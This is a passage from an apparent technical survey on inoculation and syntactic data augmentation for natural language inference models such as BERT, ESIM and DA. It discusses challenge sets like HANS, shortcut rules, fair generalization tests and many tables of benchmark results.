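| Model | Logic fragments | Monotonicity fragments | MNLI | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 83.7 | −1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | 72.0 | −5.9 |
| DA | 71.7 | 93.5 | 66.1 | −6.7 |

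BERT came close to a full recovery. The older models learned the monotonicity fragments nearly as well but lost more accuracy on the original task. Their losses were especially large when they were trained on comparisons of height, which DA, a model that ignores word order, never mastered. BERT's small loss also depended on a careful search among versions of the model. Richardson and colleagues note that versions with a lower average score often lost much of their accuracy on the original task.

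A later study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), shows the same contrast between models more starkly. It used SNLI, an older crowdsourced corpus similar to MNLI, and tested whether models account for the way "not" reverses an inference. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". BERT trained on SNLI got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right and 2.2% of the pairs with it. It apparently applied the same rule to both, much as it does with word overlap on HANS.

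Geiger and colleagues then inoculated the models with up to about 1,000 negated pairs and tested them on 200 pairs built around different words. For instance, a model could be trained on pairs about food and instruments and tested on pairs about dogs and buildings. The researchers used the lossless rule to choose among versions.

| Model | Negated pairs before | Negated pairs after | SNLI before | SNLI after |
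|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| ESIM | 39.4% | 96.2% | 87.9% | 56.9% |

ESIM scored higher than BERT on the new task but lost 31 points on the old one, a severe trade-off. BERT recovered with the same challenge set and selection rule. The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as the challenge set, and a trade-off with one model does not show that the two datasets conflict for every model.

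The study also trained BERT on the negated pairs without any SNLI training. BERT reached 96.7% accuracy with its usual pretraining and 62.3% without it, where guessing would give 50%. So most of what BERT needed to know about the words came from pretraining, and the inoculation examples taught it how to use that knowledge in sentences with "not".

### Choosing the number and mix of examples

One sample size is not enough to judge inoculation, because a model that fails after 50 examples might recover after 500. More examples do not always help, though. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) inoculated RoBERTa-large on InfoTabS, a version of NLI in which the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia. Their challenge examples included hypotheses with a detail changed so that the correct label flipped. Accuracy on these rose from 51.5% to 57.9% with 100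 examples and was 57.5% with 300.

With HANS, the sample also has to cover 30 subcases. A random draw of 100 pairs contains about three from each, but it has a (29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.4% chance of missing any particular subcase, so on average it misses one of the 30. Drawing a fixed number from each subcase avoids this, so a subcase is left out only when the experiment is designed that way.

If nearly all the challenge examples have the same label, the model can do well on them by always giving that label, and its accuracy on the original data will fall. Liu and colleagues left the antonym stress test out of their main analysis because every pair in it is a contradiction.

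Fine-tuning on challenge examples that lack one label can lower accuracy on that label. The edited examples that Gupta and colleagues used in 2021 included no neutral pairs. After training on 100 of them, the model's accuracy on the standard InfoTabS test fell from 74.9% to 67.4%, which they classed as a trade-off. But accuracy on a sample of unedited entailment and contradiction pairs fell by only about one point, so most of the loss probably came from neutral pairs, which were missing from the fine-tuning data. This explanation does not work for their second experiment, which changed facts in the tables, because accuracy on unedited entailment and contradiction pairs also fell, from 72% to 66%.

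HANS poses this problem in a different form because it has two labels and an MNLI model has three. Marking every non-entailed HANS pair as neutral would train the model to predict "neutral" over "contradiction" for reasons unrelated to the heuristics. Training a two-label model avoids this, and Singhal and colleagues reduced their tasks to two labels. Another option is to keep three labels and add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction before calculating the error on a HANS pair, so that either label counts as non-entailment. In both cases the sample should have equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, preferably from matching constructions, such as entailed and non-entailed passives.

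### Setting the learning rate and deciding when to stop

The best learning rate depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues (2021) tried three. At 0.0001 and 0.00005, training did not converge and the model did badly on the development set, so they used 0.00001 throughout. If they had tried only the two higher rates, they might have blamed the model for a problem with the training procedure.

Deciding when to stop fine-tuning by accuracy on the original development set lets the researcher see when the model is forgetting the original task, and it requires no challenge examples beyond those in the training sample. A claim that 100 examples were enough would be weaker if another 1,000 had been used to decide when to stop. However, accuracy on the original set may begin to fall before the model has learned much from the challenge examples. Some later studies fix the amount of training in advance.

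Both the original rule for choosing a learning rate and the lossless rule use challenge scores. Liu and colleagues stopped each run without consulting the challenge set, but then reported the learning rate with the best challenge score. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, since the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. It would be cleaner to choose among versions using a third part of the challenge set, separate from the training and test parts, and to use the test part only once. The reported number of examples required would then include both the training and selection examples.

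A control model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary MNLI pairs is also useful. Min and colleagues note in their 2025 study of NLI that training BERT on MNLI for more than ten passes, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its HANS scores without any challenge examples. Seven extra passes amount to about 2.7 million training pairs, so this effect is unlikely to explain a recovery after a few hundred pairs, but it could matter in longer fine-tuning.

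### Mixing in ordinary examples and other challenge sets

Liu and colleagues trained on challenge examples alone, but adding some ordinary examples is a simple way to limit forgetting. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, did this with an SNLI-trained ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT. They first found single words that pushed the model towards a wrong answer when placed before the hypothesis. "Nobody", for example, made it more likely to answer "contradiction". Such words cut its accuracy from 90% to 26% on entailed pairs and from 87% to 26% on neutral pairs.

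One pass through 6,000 training examples, half with a trigger word and half unchanged, brought accuracy on the attacked pairs back to 90% and 88%. This recovery took far more examples than the 100 that ESIM needed. Accuracy on ordinary entailed and neutral pairs fell by one to two points. The study did not include training on the trigger-word examples alone, so it does not show how much the unchanged ones helped.

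Fine-tuning a model to fix one weakness can make another worse. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, returned to InfoTabS with five kinds of edited hypotheses. They inoculated RoBERTa-large on each kind separately, then on mixtures. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training examples | Standard test | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Misspellings | Paraphrases |
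|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 47 | 67 | 70 | 57 | 67 |
| 500 negation | 67 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 53 | 62 |
| 500 numbers | 62 | 50 | 85 | 83 | 47 | 58 |
| 500 locations | 56 | 54 | 85 | 86 | 47 | 54 |
| 500 misspellings | 75 | 44 | 64 | 66 | 59 | 68 |
| 500 paraphrases | 74 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
| 100 of each kind | 70 | 58 | 79 | 79 | 56 | 66 |
| 500 of each kind | 73 | 66 | 82 | 81 | 57 | 66 |

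Training on negation, numbers or locations produced trade-offs. Training on misspellings or paraphrases barely changed accuracy on the same kind of edit; ESIM similarly failed to adapt to spelling errors. Gains from training on numbers carried over almost completely to locations, and vice versa, perhaps because both edits replace one fact in the hypothesis with another.

Fine-tuning on 100 examples of each kind, 500 in total, raised average challenge accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered accuracy on the standard test by about 2 points. Fine-tuning on 500 location examples lowered standard test accuracy by 17 points. A mixture with 500 examples of each kind raised average challenge accuracy by 8.5 points with almost no loss on the standard test, though accuracy on tables about new topics fell by 3 points.

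When the researchers trained the model on the five kinds one after another, it tended to forget the earlier ones, and the average change ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 4.4, depending on the order. Mixed training also helped two larger language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, but not the smaller Flan-T5-L. For HANS, these results suggest training on the three groups together, unless the aim is to test whether training on one affects another.

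### Choosing examples by difficulty

A small random sample of challenge examples may include many that the model already handles. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tried to pick more useful ones. Their task was reading comprehension, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. The challenge set, Adversarial SQuAD, adds a misleading sentence to some passages.

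They trained ELECTRA-small on the challenge set for five passes and, after each pass, scored how closely its answer to each question matched the correct one. They then went back to the original model and trained it for one pass on the 500 most ambiguous questions, meaning those whose scores varied most. The name "cartographic" comes from an earlier technique that maps a dataset by how a model's answers change during training. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. TriviaQA is a separate set of trivia questions.

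| Treatment | Original SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 48.0 |
| 500 ambiguous examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 46.9 |

Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples improved performance on the challenge set more than fine-tuning on a larger sample of random examples. In these results, it also reduced performance on both SQuAD and TriviaQA slightly more, contrary to Chen and Tanrikulu's claim that it does less damage outside the challenge set.

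The reduction in examples is also smaller than it appears, because finding the ambiguous questions required labels for the whole challenge set. The paper doesn't describe a separate test set. If the 500 training questions came from the 1,787 in the challenge set, the model had already seen 28% of the test questions, and seeing the answers would have helped it most on the ambiguous ones.

Selecting HANS examples by difficulty would probably mean selecting among subcases, because pairs from one template differ only in their words. The sample could fill up with a few constructions that the model answers inconsistently and leave out those it consistently gets wrong, such as the passives.

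## What a quick recovery does and does not show

When ESIM recovered on the word overlap stress test after 100 examples, Liu and colleagues concluded that MNLI had lacked examples of that kind. The inference is appealing because 100 examples seem too few to teach a model something it wasn't already close to doing. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A model trained on the original data scores much lower on the challenge set than on the original test.
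2. After fine-tuning on a few challenge examples, it scores about as well on new challenge pairs as on the original test, and it keeps its original accuracy.
3. A model that succeeds on new challenge pairs has learned the phenomenon that the challenge set targets.
4. A model that learns a phenomenon from a few examples already had what it needed to represent it.
5. Therefore the original failure came from a gap in the data, not from a limit of the model.

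We can settle premises 1 and 2 by measuring enough runs, but premise 3 is weak. In most inoculation experiments, the same program generates the training and test pairs, so any accidental pattern in its output appears in both. A model that learns such a pattern will pass the test without learning what the builders of the challenge set intended.

### Numerical reasoning without arithmetic

One of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues covers numerical reasoning. Its premises come from algebra word problems, and its hypotheses change or qualify a number. For example, a premise about 350 pounds of cement entails that there are less than 750 pounds. Annotators judged 98% of a sample of pairs trivial for a person. The six models in the original study scored between 21% and 31%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

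Fine-tuning on 100 examples closed ESIM's entire performance gap on this test, and 750 examples closed DA's. Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and looked for an easier way to pass the test. They found three rules that depend only on where the phrases "more than" and "less than" occur. The rules apply in order, each to the pairs left over from the one before.

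| Rule | Pairs covered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence has the phrase: answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 | 0 |
| The hypothesis has the phrase: answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 | 132 |
| Only the premise has the phrase: answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 | 1,231 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 | 1,363 |

The rules classify 82% of the pairs correctly without using any numbers. ESIM and DA score in the 70s on MNLI, so a model could close its whole performance gap with these rules alone.

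They work because of how Naik and colleagues generated the pairs. To make an entailed pair, their program changed a number and put "more than" or "less than" in front of it. To make a neutral pair, it swapped the premise and hypothesis of an entailed pair, which moved the phrase to the other sentence. About half of the contradictions changed a number without adding a phrase. (The published recipe puts the phrase in the hypothesis of entailed pairs, while the counts above put it in the premise. One description must have the two sentences the wrong way round, but the phrase gives the label away in either case.)

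The rules get every neutral pair and 97% of the entailed pairs right, but only 49% of the contradictions. A better test would score an inoculated model on just the 1,363 pairs that the rules get wrong, to show whether it had learned anything about numbers.

Both models also lost a good deal of accuracy on MNLI, so Liu and colleagues classed the result as a trade-off rather than a recovery. They argue that closing the gap at such a loss suggests the challenge set tests one narrow aspect of a phenomenon. The loss is a useful warning sign, but models can learn a shortcut without losing accuracy on MNLI.

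### The distractor in the last sentence

Adversarial SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, is an example. Jia and Liang (2017) built it in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* by ending each passage with a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In one case, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage ends with an invented claim about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

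Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF, a reading comprehension network, on 400 of these examples. The model closed more than 60% of its gap but lost 7% on ordinary SQuAD. Jia and Liang had already trained BiDAF from scratch on a mixture of ordinary and distractor examples, which avoided nearly all of that loss. They then tested the retrained model on a variant with the distractor at the start of the passage and different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The table gives F1 scores.

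| Test | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and distractor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor last, usual fake answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor first, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The added examples closed 87% of the gap on the original distractors and 12% on the moved ones, and lowered the score on ordinary questions by 0.7 points. The first two rows alone would have looked like a recovery. Jia and Liang suspected that the model had learned only to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

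Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two changes. They used a stronger descendant of BiDAF and made distractor examples 20% of its training data. In one version, the distractors always came last and used the fixed fake answers. In the other, they appeared at random positions and used fake answers from a large pool.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor first, new fake answers |
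|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| With fixed distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| With varied distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

For the model trained on fixed distractors, moving the distractor to the front lowered the score by 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5, so position was the main shortcut. A model trained on distractors that always came first showed the opposite pattern, scoring 80 with distractors at the front and 60 with them at the end.

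The model trained on varied distractors did about equally well on every version. So a gap in the training data was a large part of the problem, though the fixed distractors could not have shown this. Wang and Bansal also told the model which words are synonyms or antonyms, in case its word representations lacked this information. This added about 2 points on the original distractors, compared with 34 from the varied training data.

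### Varying syntax and vocabulary separately

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) ran the fullest test of premise 3 for NLI in *Diversify Your Datasets*. To find out whether a model inoculated on one set of sentences had learned a phenomenon or only that set, they made the training and test sentences differ in one controlled respect at a time.

They studied dative alternation, which is the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", and number comparison, as when "3 apples" entails "more than 2 apples". For each phenomenon, they turned premises from the MNLI training set into templates by replacing at least four phrases with slots, while keeping the words that mattered to the phenomenon. Crowdworkers wrote six fillers for each slot, each at most one word longer or shorter than the original phrase. Combining the fillers gave hundreds of premises with nearly the same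 syntax but different words.

A program then produced the hypotheses. For example, the premise "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land" entails that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, and that they have promised to lend some of their land. The hypothesis "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy" counts as a contradiction, because it makes Italy the thing lent. This hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so the subsequence heuristic wrongly predicts entailment, as it does for the corresponding pairs in HANS.

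For numbers, the program replaced the number and its qualifier ("more than", "less than" or nothing) and computed the label. Each template had 22 kinds of hypothesis. Unlike in the earlier stress test, the position of a phrase does not reveal the label, since the qualifier can appear in either sentence with any of the three labels.

Rozen and colleagues sorted the templates by complexity. Simple premises had fewer than 16 words, with the key word near the top of the parse tree. Complex ones had more than 25 words, with the key word deep in the tree. The 28 dative templates produced 91,000 pairs, and the 30 number templates produced 602,000.

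#### The simple test

BERT trained on MNLI got nearly all the entailed dative pairs right but only 2% of the contradictions. On the number pairs it scored 40% overall and 2% on neutral pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a mixture of simple, medium and complex templates, tested it on templates not used in training, and averaged the results over five such splits.

With up to 4,000 training examples, accuracy on dative contradictions rose to about 90%, and accuracy on MNLI fell by about 2 points. BERT needed more examples to learn the number pairs. It did well after 10,000 and was nearly perfect after 100,000, but its accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5 points. By the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, both results point to a gap in MNLI, although the loss with the number pairs is large enough to suggest a trade-off.

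#### The controlled tests

Next, Rozen and colleagues changed either the syntax or the vocabulary and held the other fixed. For datives, the new vocabulary was a different main verb, in templates that BERT had trained on. For numbers, it was a different range. BERT trained on 30–49, and the tests used 30–49, 60–79 and 200–299.

| What differs from the training data | Dative alternation | Comparing numbers |
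|---|---|---|
| New vocabulary, same syntax | About the same accuracy with a new verb | Below 70% in a new range, even after 20,000 examples |
| Complex syntax after training on simple syntax | Lower than after training on complex syntax | At most 3.2 points lower after 3,000 examples |

BERT showed opposite weaknesses on the two phenomena. It generalized dative alternation to new verbs but needed complex sentences in its training data to do well on complex test sentences. With numbers, sentence complexity hardly mattered, probably because the relevant phrase is short and the rest of the sentence stays the same. But the model could not generalize to another range of numbers, and its accuracy there seemed to have levelled off. The curve for four-digit numbers was almost the same as the one for 200–299.

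Memorization would explain this, because the range 30–49 contains 20 whole numbers, which make 400 ordered pairs. With three possible qualifiers on each side, there are at most 3,600 combinations, so a model trained on 20,000 examples can be shown many of them several times. Rozen and colleagues conclude that BERT had mostly memorized particular pairs of numbers and that the failure reflects an inherent weakness of the model.

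This reverses the conclusion of the simple test, which attributed the number failure to missing data. The simple test was already stricter than a random split because it used new templates. But its training and test numbers both came from 2–999, so it didn't test the model's knowledge of numbers outside that range. For dative alternation, the conclusion that data was missing still holds, but the missing data must include complex sentences.

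### What success on new words leaves open

In the 2020 study of negation by Geiger and colleagues, BERT's recovery on negated pairs with unseen key words is no evidence that it works out which part of a sentence "not" applies to. A simple bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, reached 95.5% on the same test, though it lost 13 points on SNLI. A model can therefore solve the pairs without word order, by checking whether "not" is present and which of two words is broader. An order-blind model is an easy control to run on any challenge set meant to test syntax.

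Geiger and colleagues themselves call success on unseen words weak evidence, because a model can give the right answers without computing them in the intended way. They used interchange interventions to look inside BERT. While BERT processed one pair, they replaced the list of numbers it had computed for a key word with the list from another pair. If that list records which word is broader, the answer should flip exactly when the two pairs have opposite word relations.

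They made about 7 million such swaps, one for every pair of examples. The largest group they found in which every swap had the predicted effect contained 98 examples, and a group of even 20 would almost never arise by chance. But the group is under 4% of the dataset's 2,678 examples. The search tested every pair at only one of 36 candidate places in the network, so BERT may use the intended procedure more widely. The result supports a partial version of premise 3, in which the model handles some sentences by the intended procedure and others in ways that remain unknown.

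The same study bears on premise 4, that quick learning shows the model already had what it needed. ESIM normally starts from pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers derived from how words are used in a large body of text. With these vectors and no SNLI training, it reached 98% on the negated pairs, but without them it scored 35.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. So the premise holds for the network together with its pretrained vectors, but not for the network's design alone. A claim that "the model" was capable all along should specify which it means.

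Counting how often a word occurs can miss a gap in the training data, because the examples also have to require the relevant inference. SNLI has only 38 examples with negation in both sentences and MNLI has about 18,000, yet adding MNLI to the training data left the results almost unchanged.

### When a model does not recover

A failure to recover is evidence of a limit in the model only if the fine-tuning gave the model a reasonable chance to learn.

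Rozen and colleagues may have used the wrong learning rate when they fine-tuned BERT. They set it to 0.0000007, which is lower than any rate in the search by Liu and colleagues. Richardson and colleagues found that every model they tried was sensitive to the learning rate. The low rate may be part of the reason BERT needed 10,000 examples to do well on numbers.

Liu and colleagues may also have used too few examples. They stopped at 1,000, and a model that needs 10,000 could look like a case of "no change" in their design. Similar doubts apply to any failure where accuracy is still rising at the largest sample size. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) trained BERT to tell whether two questions with nearly the same words are paraphrases. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are not. BERT was still improving when its training data included all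 12,000 such pairs.

An uneven mix of labels can also hide a failure. Only 31% of these pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "no" would score about 69%. Before training on the pairs, DA labelled most as paraphrases and scored 33%. Afterwards it scored 67%. A second measure, based on how well the model ranks the pairs, rose from 26 to 51 out of 100, so DA had learned something, but much less than its accuracy suggests.

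### A clear model limit

The clearest case is DA, which cannot distinguish premises that differ only in word order. If a test consists of pairs of such premises, and the two premises in each pair have opposite labels, DA cannot score above 50%, however it is trained.

McCoy and colleagues confirmed the prediction on HANS. They added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs, covering all thirty subcases, to the MNLI training data. BERT, ESIM and SPINN then did very well on HANS, while DA still did poorly on the subcases that depend on word order. DA's accuracy on MNLI also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%, perhaps because the model could fit the new pairs only by losing rules that worked elsewhere.

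Zhang and colleagues also repaired DA by taking its word representations from a recurrent network, so that they reflected word order. They compared this version with the original on a second set of paraphrase pairs, drawn from Wikipedia. They trained each model once on 49,000 human-labelled pairs alone, and once on 656,000 automatically labelled pairs followed by the human-labelled ones. Always answering "no" would score about 56%.

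| Model | Human-labelled pairs only | Automatically labelled pairs first |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| DA | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| DA with a recurrent network | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The extra data did not improve DA, but it raised the model's score by 20 points once the suspected component had been repaired. This is far better evidence of a model limit than a single failure to recover.

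### What a fair test requires

Most cases are less clear, because the model receives all the information it needs and still fails on new material. Whether that failure counts against the model depends on what its training data contained. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) give a formal standard. They describe a task as a tree of small functions, each of which takes the outputs of those below it. Their reference learner is given the shape of the tree and keeps a lookup table for each function. A training set is fair if this learner can work out the whole task from it, which it can if the examples cover every input that each function can receive.

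Their worked example uses logical sentences of the form A ⇒ B, where each side is true (T) or false (F). The whole sentence is false only when the left side is true and the right side is false. Each sentence also has an operator before B, either ¬, which reverses B's value, or ε, which leaves it unchanged. This makes eight possible sentences, and the following four are a fair training set.

| Training sentence | Value of the right side | Value of the whole |
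|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | T |

Both ¬ and ε occur with T and with F, and ⇒ occurs with all four combinations of values, so the reference learner can work out the unseen sentence T ⇒ ¬T. The third row shows that ¬T is F, and the first row shows that T ⇒ F is F. Without the third row, no example would show what ¬ does to T, so a model that failed on T ⇒ ¬T would be missing data, whatever its design. The learner also needs the middle column, since the value of the whole sentence doesn't always reveal the value of its right side.

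The researchers applied this standard to NLI with artificial sentences built on patterns such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". The difficulty came from combinations of "every", "some", "no", "not every" and "not". They trained six kinds of network on 500,000 examples, which included the correct relation between each pair of matching phrases. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
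|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88% | 54% |
| Recurrent network | 98% | 53% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 74% | 47% |
| Tree network, each sentence separately | 67% | 54% |
| Tree network, both sentences together | 99.7% | 80% |
| The same, with a more powerful combining function | 99.9% | 90% |

The researchers designed the data to be sufficient for the task, so the poor scores count against the models. Doubling the size of the models' word representations made almost no difference. The networks that did better combine the two sentences phrase by phrase, as the task requires. All six models failed when the researchers withheld the relations between phrases, but that version of the task was unfair, so those failures don't count against them. The researchers also show that some earlier tests were unfair, including one that held out every example of a particular pair of quantifiers,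 such as "all" and "some", and then tested the model on that pair.

By this standard, the number test of Rozen and colleagues is less conclusive than it appears. In the training range, 30–49, the tens digit is always 3 or 4, and no training example compares 60 with 79. If comparing two numbers counts as a single function, the reference learner would also fail on the new ranges. The experiment shows that BERT, unlike a person, didn't learn a general rule from a narrow range, but it doesn't show whether BERT would have learned one from more varied numbers.

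Pretraining complicates the matter because BERT's pretraining data contained many numbers, and it is hard to check whether they were sufficient. The 2019 experiments avoided this problem by using invented words and untrained networks. The later negation study offers a practical substitute for use with pretrained models. BERT's high accuracy on pairs without "not" showed that it had learned how the key words were related, and fine-tuning then gave it examples of how "not" affects other words. It was therefore fair to expect BERT to combine the two. The equivalent for HANS would be to confirm that a model can identify the subject and object of a passive sentence before counting its errors on passives as a failure to use that knowledge.

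### Which conclusion each pattern supports

The table assumes several runs, balanced labels and a search over learning rates.

| Result after fine-tuning | Conclusion it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery on new pairs from the same generator | The model can learn some rule that works on this challenge set | Whether the rule is the intended one |
| Recovery by an order-blind model too | The challenge set does not require word order | Whether a stronger model uses word order anyway |
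| Recovery that extends to new vocabulary | The rule does not depend on particular words | Whether it depends on particular sentence patterns |
| Recovery that extends to new vocabulary and more complex syntax | A data gap is the likely cause of the original failure | Whether the rule reaches other constructions |
| Recovery that stops at new vocabulary or syntax | The model learned a narrower rule than intended | Whether more varied training data would broaden it |
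| Better challenge accuracy with a loss on the original test | The two datasets reward different rules or label frequencies, or the challenge set is narrow | Whether mixing in original examples would prevent the loss |
| No recovery at any sample size tried | A model limit is possible | Whether the training data were sufficient for a fair test |
| No recovery until one component of the model changes | That component was the limit | Whether the repaired model learns the intended rule |

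## Making training examples that break the heuristics

Unlike inoculation, syntactic augmentation mixes the new examples into the training data from the start, so the model is less likely to forget one kind of example while learning the other. MNLI has few suitable examples, so researchers have to make them. They mainly do this by filling in templates like those behind HANS or by applying a grammatical rule to sentences from an existing corpus.

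### New pairs from the HANS templates

In the study that introduced HANS, McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 more pairs from the same thirty subcases. None of the new pairs was identical to a test pair, and half were non-entailed. Adding them to the MNLI training set made it about 8% larger. After retraining, BERT, ESIM and SPINN did very well on HANS, but DA still did poorly where word order matters.

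The table shows how the added pairs affected percentage accuracy on the MNLI test set.

| Model | MNLI only | MNLI and HANS-like pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4 | 66.0 | −6.4 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 77.6 | +0.3 |
| SPINN | 67.0 | 63.9 | −3.1 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 84.4 | +0.3 |

The gains for BERT and ESIM are too small to mean much, since BERT's MNLI accuracy can differ by a point between training runs. DA's drop is consistent with its inability to use word order. SPINN's drop is harder to explain because SPINN did learn the HANS constructions.

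Since the training and test pairs share thirty patterns, a model could have memorized which label goes with each. McCoy and colleagues checked this by withholding some of the patterns from training, with mixed results. The template sentences are also short and use a small vocabulary. On a separate set of overlap pairs that compare animals or people, the added examples helped BERT a lot with short sentences but only modestly with long ones.

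The experiment did not show how many examples a model needs. It used 15,000 new non-entailed pairs, more than fifty times the 261 pairs in MNLI that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic.

### Transforming sentences from MNLI

Min and colleagues used far fewer examples and made them from MNLI's own sentences, which differ from HANS in both vocabulary and structure. The procedure is automatic:

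1. Take the parse trees supplied with MNLI, leaving out the telephone transcripts, which are noisier.
2. Find sentences whose main clause has a subject, a verb and exactly one object.
3. Discard a sentence if its subject or object is a personal pronoun, or if its main verb is "be" or "have".
4. Swap the subject and object. Keep the tense, and change the verb where necessary to agree with its new subject.
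5. Label the new pair.

The third step removes sentences that would transform badly. These include sentences with pronouns that would have to change form, such as from "me" to "I", and sentences with the verbs "be" or "have". Swapping the two sides of "be" often leaves the meaning the same, as in "The winner is the senator", and "have" rarely works in the passive. The fourth step transforms the remaining sentences. For example, "The movie stars Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise" becomes "Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise star the movie".

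Let (p, h, ℓ) be a pair from MNLI with premise p, hypothesis h and label ℓ. INV(h) is h with its subject and object swapped, and PASS(h) is h in the passive. The arrow → means entailment and ↛ means non-entailment. Each transformation has two versions, both of which use the transformed h as the hypothesis. The "original premise" version keeps p as the premise, and the "transformed hypothesis" version replaces p with the original h.

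| Strategy | Source pair | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | (p, h, →) | (p, INV(h), ↛) |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | (p, h, any label) | (h, INV(h), ↛) |
| Passivization, original premise | (p, h, ℓ) | (p, PASS(h), ℓ) |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | (p, h, any label) | (h, PASS(h), →) and (h, PASS(INV(h)), ↛) |

Passivization alone preserves a sentence's meaning, so the original premise version can keep the old label. The transformed hypothesis version also makes a non-entailed pair by swapping the subject and object before forming the passive.

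Min and colleagues illustrate this with an MNLI pair about paintings by El Greco. The premise p is "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", and the hypothesis h is "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos".

| Strategy | New premise | New hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, original premise | p | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | ↛ |
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | h | 16 El Grecos contain this small collection. | ↛ |
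| Passivization, original premise | p | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | → |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | h | 16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection. | → |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | h | This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos. | ↛ |

Inversion with the original premise requires a source pair in which p entails h, because otherwise there is no general rule for how INV(h) relates to p. MNLI yielded only 1,215 examples of this kind, from fewer than 1% of its entailed pairs, and the researchers limited every other strategy to the same number. Inversion with a transformed hypothesis needs only one sentence at a time, so it could draw on any English text.

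### How the strategies compared

For each strategy, Min and colleagues made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 examples. They added one set at a time to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT on the result. They did 15 runs per set for inversion with a transformed hypothesis and five per set for everything else. The 100 BERT models fine-tuned without the added examples served as the baseline. They also tested sets that were roughly half inversion and half passivization. As a control, they shuffled the words in both sentences of a pair and gave the pair a random label. This tested whether a model could learn from scrambled text that shared words alone support no conclusion.

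MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84% throughout. The next table gives percentage accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS, where baseline accuracy was 28%.

| Strategy | 101 examples | 405 examples | 1,215 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, transformed hypothesis | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Inversion, original premise | 7 | 40 | 44 |
| Passivization, transformed hypothesis | 41 | 43 | 31 |
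| Passivization, original premise | 23 | 35 | 54 |
| Both, transformed hypothesis | 32 | 64 | 71 |
| Both, original premise | 42 | 25 | 36 |
| Random shuffling | 26 | 19 | 35 |

Inversion with a transformed hypothesis did best by a wide margin. Adding 405 examples, about 0.1% of MNLI's size, raised accuracy by 43 points, and tripling that number added only two more points.

Many of the other differences could be noise. Untreated models have a standard deviation of 12 points on these pairs, so the mean of five runs has a standard error of 12/√5 ≈ 5.4 points. A strategy with no effect would therefore usually score between about 17% and 39%. Random shuffling stays inside that range at all three sizes. Passivization mostly stays inside it or just above it, although it reached 54% with 1,215 examples and the original premise. The researchers also drew each set only once, so the figures don't show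 how much the scores depend on which sentences were drawn.

Accuracy on non-entailed pairs is only half of the result, so the table below also gives accuracy on entailed lexical overlap pairs. It includes balanced accuracy and an approximate d', both calculated from these two accuracies. All the added examples are of the transformed hypothesis type.

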